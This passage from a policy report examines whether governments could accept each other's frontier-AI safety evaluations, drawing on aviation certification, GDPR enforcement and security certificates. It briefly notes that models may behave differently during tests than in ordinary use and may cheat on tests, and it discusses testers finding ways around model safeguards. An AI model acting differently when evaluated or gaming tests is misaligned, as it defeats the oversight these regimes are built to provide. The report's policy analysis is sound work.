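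An independent reviewer might have questioned Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so on that assumption the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot intervened. The review found no studies supporting the FAA's standard reaction times, and several studies in which pilots took much longer.

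Relying on a foreign regulator is a separate fault from supervising a manufacturer poorly. Better supervision of Boeing would have protected American passengers even if no other country had relied on the FAA. And if the FAA had done all the checks itself and missed MCAS, a foreign authority that examined only what the FAA flagged would have missed it too. Poor supervision calls for more specialists at the domestic regulator and protection for employees who act on its behalf, while reliance on a foreign regulator calls for authorities to choose some of the subjects they examine themselves. When both faults occur together, a foreign authority may think it is relying on a government's judgement when it is relying on the manufacturer's.

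The regulators also shared a blind spot, because their harmonised rule for modified aircraft covered only the changes and whatever the changes affected. The sensor was unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review, even though MCAS depended on it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine parts that affect a change. Countries that apply the same flawed rule can all miss the same problem, and harmonised AI tests carry this risk too.

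More checking would not necessarily have found every problem. EASA's first review covered wiring rules and the handling of unreliable airspeed readings, but it was only after the crashes that EASA found a wiring arrangement that could make the stabiliser move uncontrollably and an airspeed procedure that overloaded the crew.

### What foreign regulators did after the crashes

After the first crash, in October 2018, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency instructions to pilots on the day they came out. Canada went further by requiring pilots to memorise all five steps of the relevant emergency procedure instead of two. The FAA estimated that, without further action, the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years. Transport Canada received the findings but did not ask for the detailed analysis until after the second crash.

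Regulators' power to act alone proved useful in March 2019. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, EASA a day later, and Canada the day after that, a few hours before the FAA.

EASA then refused to accept the FAA's verdict on the repaired aircraft and insisted on its own tests, as City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* reported. Regulators around the world had normally followed the FAA's or EASA's lead, according to Australian Aviation's *EASA states “pre-conditions” for Boeing 737 MAX’s return*. EASA (2020) said the new review took around 20 experts around 20 months. But EASA worked alongside the FAA instead of waiting for it to finish, and cleared the MAX in January 2021, only about ten weeks after the FAA did. Boeing also agreed, at EASA's urging, to improve the sensor system further, first on the larger MAX 10 and later on aircraft already in service.

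Transport Canada ran its own test flights and required different cockpit procedures and training. Nicholas Robinson, its head of civil aviation, told MPs that this did not mean the American standard was inferior, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He also told the inquiry that Canada would scrutinize FAA-certified aircraft more closely in future. Three weeks after the first crash, the two regulators had signed a plan whose eventual goal was to accept each other's certificates with little or no further review. A senior Canadian official later said that this would deprive Canada of "the ability to calibrate" its decisions, and that the plan was not meant for large airliners.

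Some people had reservations about the change. Broderick, in *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*, asked whether regulators were sharing leadership or acting independently in ways that could be disruptive. Canadian manufacturers warned the inquiry that leaving the recognition system would badly damage their industry.

The system has survived, and foreign regulators still make their own checks. EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* (2025) sets out subjects that deserve attention when EASA validates an American design, and the agency revises it as technology and experience change. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA were both still reviewing documents for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, according to Aviación al Día's *Boeing 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 certification enters final stretch* (2026).

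An AI regulator that accepts foreign results should therefore keep the right to check them and to examine things that neither the developer nor the foreign tester has flagged. For example, it could repeat a few tests chosen at random and keep each question open until it gets an answer. It also needs staff who can think of the right questions.

Aviation is a poor guide to how long such checks can take, because a developer would probably replace an AI model before a 20-month review of it ended. Crashes also leave wreckage and flight recorders, whereas a developer may never learn that somebody used its model to plan an attack. A country can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, though it can close its airspace to an aircraft.

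In both fields, a foreign regulator's right to check is worth less if the home government controls the evidence. US export controls limited what the Joint Authorities Technical Review could see, even though the FAA had invited the foreign experts to take part.

### Data protection: one lead authority and a queue

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. If a company handles people's data in several member states, the data protection authority in the country where it has its main European establishment normally leads the case. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so complaints about them from Vienna or Madrid usually end up with the Irish Data Protection Commission.

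The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority. If it can't reach that majority, it decides by simple majority within another two weeks. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

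On the GDPR's first day, an Austrian user complained that Facebook was forcing people to accept personalised advertising. The case went to the Irish authority, which as lead authority took until October 2021, about 40 months, to circulate a draft decision to the others. The Irish authority thought Facebook could in principle rely on its contract with users to justify the advertising. Ten of the 47 authorities concerned objected to parts of the draft. The Board rejected the contract argument in December 2022, and the Irish authority fined Meta €210 million at the end of that month, about 55 months after the complaint. The original GDPR sets deadlines for objections and votes, but none for the lead authority's investigation.

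In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Critics also thought the Irish authority was too lenient with companies that bring the country jobs and tax revenue. The Board's interventions give this criticism some support. The Irish authority proposed a fine of no more than €50 million for WhatsApp, but the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In a case about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, it proposed no fine for Meta, but the Board required one, which was set at €1.2 billion.

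The Irish authority has a reasonable defence. It has to investigate some of the world's richest companies under Irish rules of fair procedure, and they will probably challenge the result in court. A count of unresolved cases in 2021 included many that were still at an early stage. The authority says it imposed about two-thirds of the value of all GDPR fines in Europe in 2022, though part of that came from increases the Board required. Its later decisions have met less resistance. No other authority objected to its draft decision before it fined TikTok €530 million in 2025.

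The EU has since tried to repair the procedure. A regulation adopted in November 2025 generally gives the lead authority 15 months to complete an investigation, or 12 months for simple cases. The most complex cases can have up to 12 months more, but even that total of 27 months is well short of the 40 that the Facebook draft took. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the key issues, so that they can disagree before it has spent years on a draft. The new rules apply only from April 2027, so nobody knows yet whether authorities will meet the deadlines.

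The GDPR already lets an authority impose measures in its own country for up to three months, without waiting for the lead authority, if it sees an urgent need to protect people. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this power in 2023 to temporarily ban Meta's behavioural advertising. The Board then extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

A lead authority for AI would need similar protection against becoming a bottleneck. It would need deadlines for its own work as well as for objections, and other regulators would need a way to act if it doesn't. Money and staff from the other countries would also help, since the host country otherwise pays for investigations on everyone's behalf.

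Facebook could continue the disputed advertising during the investigation, so the delay mainly harmed users. If an AI developer had to wait for approval before releasing a model, however, delay would mainly harm the developer, and governments would come under pressure to allow the release once the deadline had passed. That could be dangerous if the tests were unfinished.

The bigger difference is that Ireland and Austria apply the same regulation, and EU courts can make both follow it. In January 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the Irish authority's challenge to the Board's power to require further investigation. If an American agency led AI cases for Europe and Japan, no common court could overrule it, and the agency would be dealing with companies important to its own economy. The AI Act avoids the problem inside the EU because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

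### Security certificates: accepting less

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The manufacturer states what the product protects and against which threats, and an approved laboratory examines whether it does. A national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, around 30 countries accept certificates from the members qualified to issue them, so a firewall certified in Germany does not need a second evaluation in Japan.

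The standard has seven assurance levels, and until 2014 members recognised certificates up to the fourth. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. Windows 2000, for instance, received a level 4 certificate in 2002 on the assumption that its users were not hostile. That assumption could be fair in a well-run office, but not for a computer exposed to the internet.

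Thorough evaluations also depend more on the evaluators' judgment. At the fourth level, evaluators study the product's design and part of its source code, then decide which weaknesses to look for. Two competent laboratories may choose different attacks and reach different conclusions. Such evaluations were slow and expensive, and a manufacturer might release a new version before the old one got its certificate.

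In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement, and they now have to recognise a certificate mainly when the laboratory has followed a "collaborative protection profile", a common set of requirements and tests for one type of product. Experts from governments, laboratories and manufacturers write each profile together. For example, a tester might present a network device with an expired digital certificate and check that it refuses the connection. A laboratory in another country can repeat this test and should get the same result. If no such profile applies, members need only recognise evaluations up to the second level, along with checks on how the manufacturer fixes flaws.

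The revision made recognition easier to justify by limiting it to shallower evaluations. A fixed list of tests can miss an attack that a skilled evaluator would have thought of. Countries can still commission deeper evaluations, but other members no longer have to accept them. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels, particularly for smart cards, where their laboratories had long experience of the same methods. Countries that know each other's testers well can apparently rely more on those testers' judgement.

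For AI, this is a reason to begin with tests that a second institute can repeat with much the same result. Singapore and South Korea got very different results for one model on the same office tasks, so those tasks would not yet qualify, although parts of them might. Governments could still exchange findings from less repeatable work, such as experts' attempts to break a model's safeguards, without promising to rely on those findings.

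In security certification, a protection profile lists what a firewall should do, so testers can check each requirement. Many AI evaluations, however, are meant to discover what a model can do, including things its developer never intended, and no list of requirements can cover that completely. Common Criteria certificates also apply to a particular version and configuration of a product, so a developer that often changes its model's safeguards would keep needing new certificates.

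The arrangement also has a national security exception, which lets a government refuse to recognise a certificate when it is considering using the product to protect classified information, or when recognition would conflict with its own law. This is tolerable because most certified products also have ordinary buyers, who still find the certificate useful. In frontier AI, the same exception could cover most of what governments want to test, and the US government already classifies some of its cyber testing. An AI agreement with a broad security exception might require its members to accept one another's results on everything except cyberattacks and biological weapons.

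## Could one country accept another's AI evaluations?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have promised to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. A regulator could fairly easily accept a foreign test report as evidence, and EU rules already leave room for this, but accepting a foreign finding that a model is safe enough would be much harder.

### Five things a country could accept

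Suppose Country A's institute has tested the hypothetical model that scored 60% in virology, and Country B must decide how much of A's work to use. The table lists what B could accept, ordered from least to most trust required.

| What B accepts | What B has to trust | What B still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test data | That A tested the right model and recorded everything | Scores the answers, interprets the result, decides |
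| A test report | A's scoring and its account of the method as well | Interprets the result, decides |
| A's competence as an evaluator | A's staff, independence and security, for every test in an agreed field | Interprets each report, decides |
| A finding that the model is above or below a risk threshold | A's choice of threshold and its judgement | Decides what to do |
| A's permission to release | A's whole decision, including how much risk it tolerates | Nothing, unless a problem appears later |

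With raw data, B can apply its own scoring rule and decide how to account for refusals. But it needs virologists to do so, and the model's answers may be too dangerous to share. The AI Office already receives a little raw data from companies. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a software fault spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time, and 30 would miss it only 4% of the time.

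Accepting a test report is the closest to current practice. Companies that have signed the Code must attach any available reports from their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code doesn't appear to require that these evaluators be European. If a company used AISI or an American laboratory, the AI Office would read a foreign report as part of a European file but wouldn't have to agree with it.

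To recognise country A's competence, country B would examine A's AI institute once, much as medicine regulators examine each other's inspectorates. B could then give weight to each new report without examining the institute again. No government appears to have assessed a foreign AI institute this thoroughly.

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is easier to accept than a finding that it hasn't. If one country's testers watched the model break into a well-protected network, another country can accept the result after reading the logs and checking that the model didn't cheat. If the model failed, it may be because the testers used poor prompts, allowed too few tries or tested a version that refused to help. But developers mostly want other countries to accept that a model is below a threshold, because that would spare them another test.

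Governments issue almost no release permissions that B could accept. AISI doesn't approve models, and under the Code the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The US government came closest to issuing permissions in June 2026, but its reported approval of Claude Fable 5 protected the model for only three days.

### Versions and updates

Developers may sell the same model with different safeguards in different countries. Suppose the version sold in country A blocks virology questions, while vetted laboratories in country B can use a version without the block. If A tests only its own version and finds it harmless, B learns almost nothing about the version its laboratories use. The result is useful in both countries if A tests the model with its safeguards off.

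B could therefore accept A's tests of the model's capabilities and run its own tests of the safeguards. It would need to know which version A had tested. A Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ. The developer could also give both countries a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights are the same, but the filters or tools around them could still differ.

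Model updates are harder to deal with, because a result can go out of date within weeks. The Code has a sensible approach that an international agreement could copy. Developers need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate, but they run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a set time or when training compute or user numbers reach a set level. They do a fuller assessment if the results call for one.

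Under such an agreement, A's January score of 60% might stay valid for six months, with a short test after each major update. If the short test gave 62% in March, the January result would stand, but if it gave 70% in May, A would repeat the full test. The time limit is necessary even if the weights never change, because better tools can make the same model more capable. A short test can still miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

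### Classified results and trade secrets

If A tested the model with details of real weapons, it may be unable to show B the questions or the answers. One solution is to build a substitute test from harmless material that requires similar skills. The Code lists such "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among acceptable methods. B could inspect the substitute test in full, but would have to take A's word that its results predict those of the secret test. If A and B are close allies, an official from B with security clearance could instead travel to A, read the original results, and tell B's authority whether they support A's conclusion.

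Secret evidence also causes legal problems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission, before it fines a company, to give the company the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts blacked out. The regulation normally lets the company's outside lawyers and experts see the full file, and it allows the Commission to withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. A classified foreign report could prompt an investigation, but the Commission would probably want evidence of its own before imposing a fine.

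Trade secrets are a more ordinary obstacle. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that a company could delay oversight under the AI Act simply by claiming confidentiality, and the authority would then have to fight for the material. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this problem. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its claim for each document and supply a version it is willing to disclose. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

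The Commission also needs a way to exchange such material with foreign authorities. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the Commission may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have made suitable confidentiality arrangements. AISI has insisted that it isn't a regulator, so it's unclear whether the provision covers it.

The developer's consent would solve most of this. A developer that wants B to skip a test could let A send B the full report, and one that refuses could take the test again in B. The Code already has a similar provision, which lets outside evaluators send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office.

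### Expertise, thresholds and doubts about the tests

Some institutes know much more than others about evaluating models. *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), reports that by March 2025 AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. If two such unequal partners agreed to recognise each other's evaluations, the less experienced one would mostly be accepting the other's results, and it might be unable to tell a good report from a bad one.

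Countries could deal with this by recognising institutes for particular subjects. The AI Office might rely on AISI for biology, for instance, while AISI relied on another institute for tests in languages its own staff don't speak. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI could lead on new test methods while the AI Office standardises them and fits them into regulation. They also propose paying researchers to rotate between the two offices, which would help the less experienced one judge what it receives. They warn that specialisation works badly if one partner's results are useful only in its own jurisdiction.

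**Different thresholds** are a problem even when everyone accepts the same score. Suppose B and C both consider a model dangerous at 65% on the virology test. B wants a safety margin of ten points and acts at 55%, while C wants three points and acts at 62%. The model that scored 60% would prompt action in B but not in C. If they had agreed to accept each other's findings, the outcome would depend on which country tested the model first.

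The remedy is for each country to accept the other's score and margin of error but apply its own threshold. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly recommend common methods for measuring risk and thresholds that suit each country's priorities. There is currently no official European threshold for another country to adopt. The Code requires companies to set their own risk tiers, so "High" in one company's policy may mean something different in another's.

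Finally, governments may doubt that the tests show enough. Models may behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. Outside evaluators often get limited access, and a test in an artificial setting may be weak evidence of what criminals could do. But these doubts also apply to B's own tests. If B repeats A's test, it gets a second measurement with the same weaknesses. B would usually learn more from a different test, or from watching how people use the model after release.

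An agreement should at least require testers to describe what access they had to the model and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. It should also let the country that accepted the report reconsider if later evidence contradicts it.

### Can the Commission rely on a foreign institute?

The Commission can use a foreign institute's work, but it can't hand over its responsibility for enforcing the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the documents obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

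The word "insufficient" helps a developer that already has a good foreign report. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a company tested its model properly for cyber risks. It could ask the company for AISI's test report. If the AI Office can tell from the report, it doesn't need its own compliance test and may have no legal ground for one. It could still test the model to investigate a systemic risk, and it would decide for itself whether the report was good enough, so the company couldn't count on avoiding a second test.

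The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. The 2026 regulation refers to an expert's ownership, governance and personnel, which suggests that organisations can apply as well as individuals. It doesn't expressly exclude foreign institutes, but they would face several difficulties:

- **Links with developers.** Experts must be independent of AI providers, under the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*. The Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. AISI's voluntary agreements might count as such contracts. They wouldn't automatically disqualify it, but the company under investigation could object.
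- **Links with governments.** The detailed rules on independence concern companies. They don't deal directly with an institute like CAISI, whose tasks include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.
- **Secrecy.** An expert must keep what it learns confidential. AISI exists to inform the British government, so it would need to keep its European work separate from the rest.

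If the Commission appointed AISI, it would be hiring AISI to carry out a European evaluation, not accepting a British one. Britain would have to negotiate for anything in return.

Individual foreign experts have an easier route, because the Commission can appoint them to its scientific panel. The rules on EUR-Lex reserve at least four-fifths of the panel's places for Europeans, which leaves a few for people from elsewhere. Members serve in a personal capacity, according to a European Commission page on the panel, so a British biologist could contribute her knowledge of testing but wouldn't represent AISI.

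The Code leaves more room than Article 92 for using another country's evaluations, because it concerns evidence that companies supply themselves. Companies may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's requirements, and the Code encourages them to share test methods and infrastructure. When they list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from bodies the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose, and the Code gives the International Network as an example. This requirement could bring the Network's findings into every company's risk assessment without a treaty, but it applies only to identifying risks, not to deciding whether they are acceptable.

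These routes cover most of the leading American developers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. A developer that hasn't signed can still submit foreign test results, but it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

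### Why Article 39 doesn't help

The AI Act does provide for mutual recognition, but for a different group of products. Makers of some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition software, must have an outside organisation check that the product meets the Act's requirements. Member states authorise these organisations, which EU law calls notified bodies. Under *Article 39* of the Act, an organisation in a non-EU country can also carry out these checks if the EU has an agreement with that country and the organisation meets the EU's requirements or an equivalent standard.

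If the EU made a mutual recognition agreement with Canada that covered face-recognition software, a laboratory in Toronto could check the software, and the software's maker could use the result in Europe. *Recital 127* encourages the European Commission to seek such agreements, in line with the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization.

The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter that doesn't use notified bodies. A developer assesses its own model, with outside evaluators where the Code requires them, and the AI Office supervises the developer. Because the EU has no certificate for frontier models, a Canadian laboratory can't issue one in a notified body's place. A company that builds a high-risk product on a frontier model might benefit from Article 39, but only for the product.

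To extend Article 39 to frontier models, lawmakers would first have to create a compulsory outside assessment for them. This would give developers another European test to pass before they could ask for a foreign one to be recognised instead. A separate agreement on how much weight the AI Office gives to foreign reports would probably be quicker and wouldn't require a new certificate.

### California and OpenAI's proposal

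In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI proposed in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that the state treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI could have used either route, since it has signed the Code and has a testing agreement with CAISI.

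The proposal had some merit because the EU Code covers most of what California wants and goes further on outside evaluation. A developer that follows the Code properly has therefore already done much of the work. The proposal would also have saved California staff time.

But OpenAI asked California to accept a signature, and a company can sign the Code without following it. Even in Europe, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, so accepting a signature would have given the Code more legal weight in California than it has in the EU. California would also have depended on the Commission to enforce the Code, and the Commission's powers to do so only began a year later. A federal agreement was a weaker option still, because such agreements are voluntary, mainly concern testing, and don't give the public the safety framework and release reports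 that SB 53 requires.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 without the European option. The law kept a narrow version of the federal option, which lets the state designate equivalent or stricter federal standards for incident reports. A developer that follows those standards must still publish its framework and its release reports under California law. The standards must come from a federal law, regulation or guidance document, so a private agreement between a company and CAISI would not qualify.

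Guidance documents can qualify, so California might not have to wait for Congress. The October 2026 federal guidance on AI agents is a candidate, but it probably wouldn't qualify. Its definition of a "control incident" doesn't focus on attackers who manipulate a model, and California would struggle to call the guidance equivalent if a developer could use it to avoid reporting a deadly attack.

California can't designate the EU's reporting rules, even though they require a company to report some incidents sooner than SB 53 does. The legislature could allow this by amending SB 53. California wouldn't need a treaty, because it would be accepting European rules without asking for anything in return.

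### The Oxford options

Thurnherr and colleagues offer the AI Office and AISI a choice of four levels of engagement, which the two bodies could set separately for each task:

- **Collaboration.** Their staff work on a problem together, for example by testing a released model as one team.
- **Coordination.** Each body does its own work but adjusts it to fit the other's. They might agree on who tests which models, or on consistent ways to accredit the organisations that develop tests.
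- **Communication.** They tell each other what they have found, and neither expects the other to act on it.
- **Separation.** They work independently because the material is too sensitive, their priorities differ, or cooperation would take more effort than it is worth.

Mutual recognition of test results comes under collaboration, the closest level. For incidents, the brief favours communication, because the AI Office and AISI may define an incident differently. For example, the AI Office could tell AISI about a serious incident in Lyon without AISI having to agree that it was serious.

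The main advantage of this approach is that the two bodies don't have to settle their whole relationship at once. They could recognise each other's scores on a standard question set, exchange notes about attacks on safeguards, and keep their work on weapons separate. The brief suggests starting with a memorandum of understanding. It also mentions a "crosswalk", a document that matches one side's terms and requirements to the other's. This would help a company see which parts of a test for AISI could also go into its European Model Report.

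Thurnherr and colleagues recommend collaborating on tests when the information involved isn't very sensitive, and keeping tests separate when they require sensitive information or deep access to a model. Most of the important tests before a release require one or the other. Under these conditions, the AI Office and AISI would therefore begin by recognising tests of models already on sale. That could spare a developer some repeated testing after release, but would do little to shorten the wait before it.

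The brief offers ideas rather than a draft agreement, and mainly recommends that others work out the details. It dates from March 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models and before the US government restricted AISI's access to such models. Both changes make a formal agreement harder. Developers now have more reason to worry about what AISI might pass to a European regulator, and AISI can't promise reports on models it may not receive.

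### The UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada came closest to using the language of recognition on 13 October 2026, when they renewed their 2024 AI security partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They also plan to exchange information about models' capabilities and methods for testing them. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

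The word "recognition" is ambiguous in this sentence because it applies to practices. It might mean that Canada will one day accept a British test of a company's safeguards, or equally that more companies will learn what good safeguards look like. The Canadian government's version, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), has the same wording, so it doesn't settle which meaning is intended.

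The plans for testing are also tentative. The two governments are "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They have not announced:

- whether they would recognise test results, the competence of each other's institutes, or only compliance with a standard;
- which models and which tests would be covered;
- whether either government would have to accept the other's results, and on what grounds it could refuse;
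- how long a result would last after a developer changed its model;
- when the standards will be ready.

The Five Eyes channels are the most practical part of the plan because they could carry classified results that the two countries couldn't publish. They wouldn't help the AI Office or institutes in France, Japan or South Korea.

A month later Britain made a looser arrangement with Norway. Their ministers agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to explore closer work between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, and to seek more "interoperable" AI governance. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and doesn't mention recognition of tests.

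Britain and Canada could try recognition on a small scale without changing any laws. The Canadian institute could agree to use AISI's score on one cyber test of a model already on sale, repeat a tenth of the runs to check it, and publish any disagreement. A developer would save little at first, because British testing is voluntary and the partnership creates no Canadian requirement that a British result could satisfy. But the two institutes would learn how often their results agree, which a regulator would want to know before relying on either of them.

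## Would shared oversight be better or weaker?

Countries that share oversight can put more expertise into each test, but a mistake by the shared tester affects all of them. Whether they are safer depends on how often separate testers would make the same mistakes, and on who controls the shared tester. In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies wanted the United States to take the lead, while 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution. The US administration rejected global regulation.

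### What the company heads proposed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three also want one governing system with international reach, on terms set by the United States, though their own texts have less in common than that suggests.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier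 models from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis gives other governments no part in running the body, but hopes it will be a starting point for international standards.

Altman wants an international body from the start. In a Financial Times article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he calls for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

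In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the US government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible standards, which he expects to be more effective and less burdensome for companies. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so his plan amounts to harmonised testing rather than a single regulator.

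OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about whether a tester should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the evaluator in OpenAI's governance proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, could not block anything. It adds that most of what the proposal depends on does not exist yet, including the organisations that would assess the models.

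In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted each developer to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November he followed this with principles for legislation, which Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes as a minimum that should not override other laws.

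All three companies would benefit from simpler rules, as Amodei acknowledges when he mentions the burden on industry. That interest is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### What governments want

The US administration does not want to answer to an international regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later, President Trump turned down Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

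The administration has nevertheless controlled what other countries can use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in the summer of 2026 seemed to surprise foreign governments and led to talks between the EU and Washington about access. For most countries, then, the alternative to a shared body is that companies and the US government make the important decisions.

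China wants a global AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Amodei's proposed coalition gives some grounds for that suspicion, because it would share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

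The EU and Britain favour common principles and closer work between existing authorities. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, promised to work on model evaluation with partners such as Canada and Britain, Mondaq reported. Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway mention compatible standards and interoperable governance, but no common regulator.

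### The Finnish-Norwegian initiative

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Moldova.

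They made three requests:

- that companies adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators;
- that governments coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and "trusted evaluation";
- that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

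The world leaders' appeal for global oversight of frontier AI is not binding and does not specify the capability levels. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). France joined five of the signatory countries in backing the Paris call in November. Participants in Paris also promised to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

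Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check whether states are keeping their promises about nuclear material, while national regulators license the power stations. A similar AI body would check what governments and companies had declared, and each country would still decide which models to allow. Its job would be harder than the IAEA's, because inspectors can visit an enrichment plant but can't tell from the outside what a data centre is training.

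The founders haven't settled where the body would belong. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reports that Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN but did not want people to reject the idea just because of the UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take it up, since smaller groups are more focused.

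Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he urged governments to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking instead. He is probably right about the delay, but governments can do both, since the European Commission can enforce the AI Act while diplomats negotiate.

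### What countries could gain by sharing

Suppose five countries each employ two people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus. Each pair has to cover virology, laboratory technique and the behaviour of AI models. If the ten worked together, some could specialise in each subject, and the group could examine a model more deeply than any pair could. But they might come to share the same assumptions. To guard against this, the countries could keep them in separate institutes that review each other's work.

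Sharing also spreads findings faster. If testers in London discover a way round a model's safeguards, people in Nairobi and Ottawa are exposed to the same weakness, but without sharing, their governments may not learn of it until somebody publishes it. Sending the details to many recipients could leak the method to criminals, so the testers could send a warning at once, with advice on what to watch for, and withhold the details until the developer has fixed the problem.

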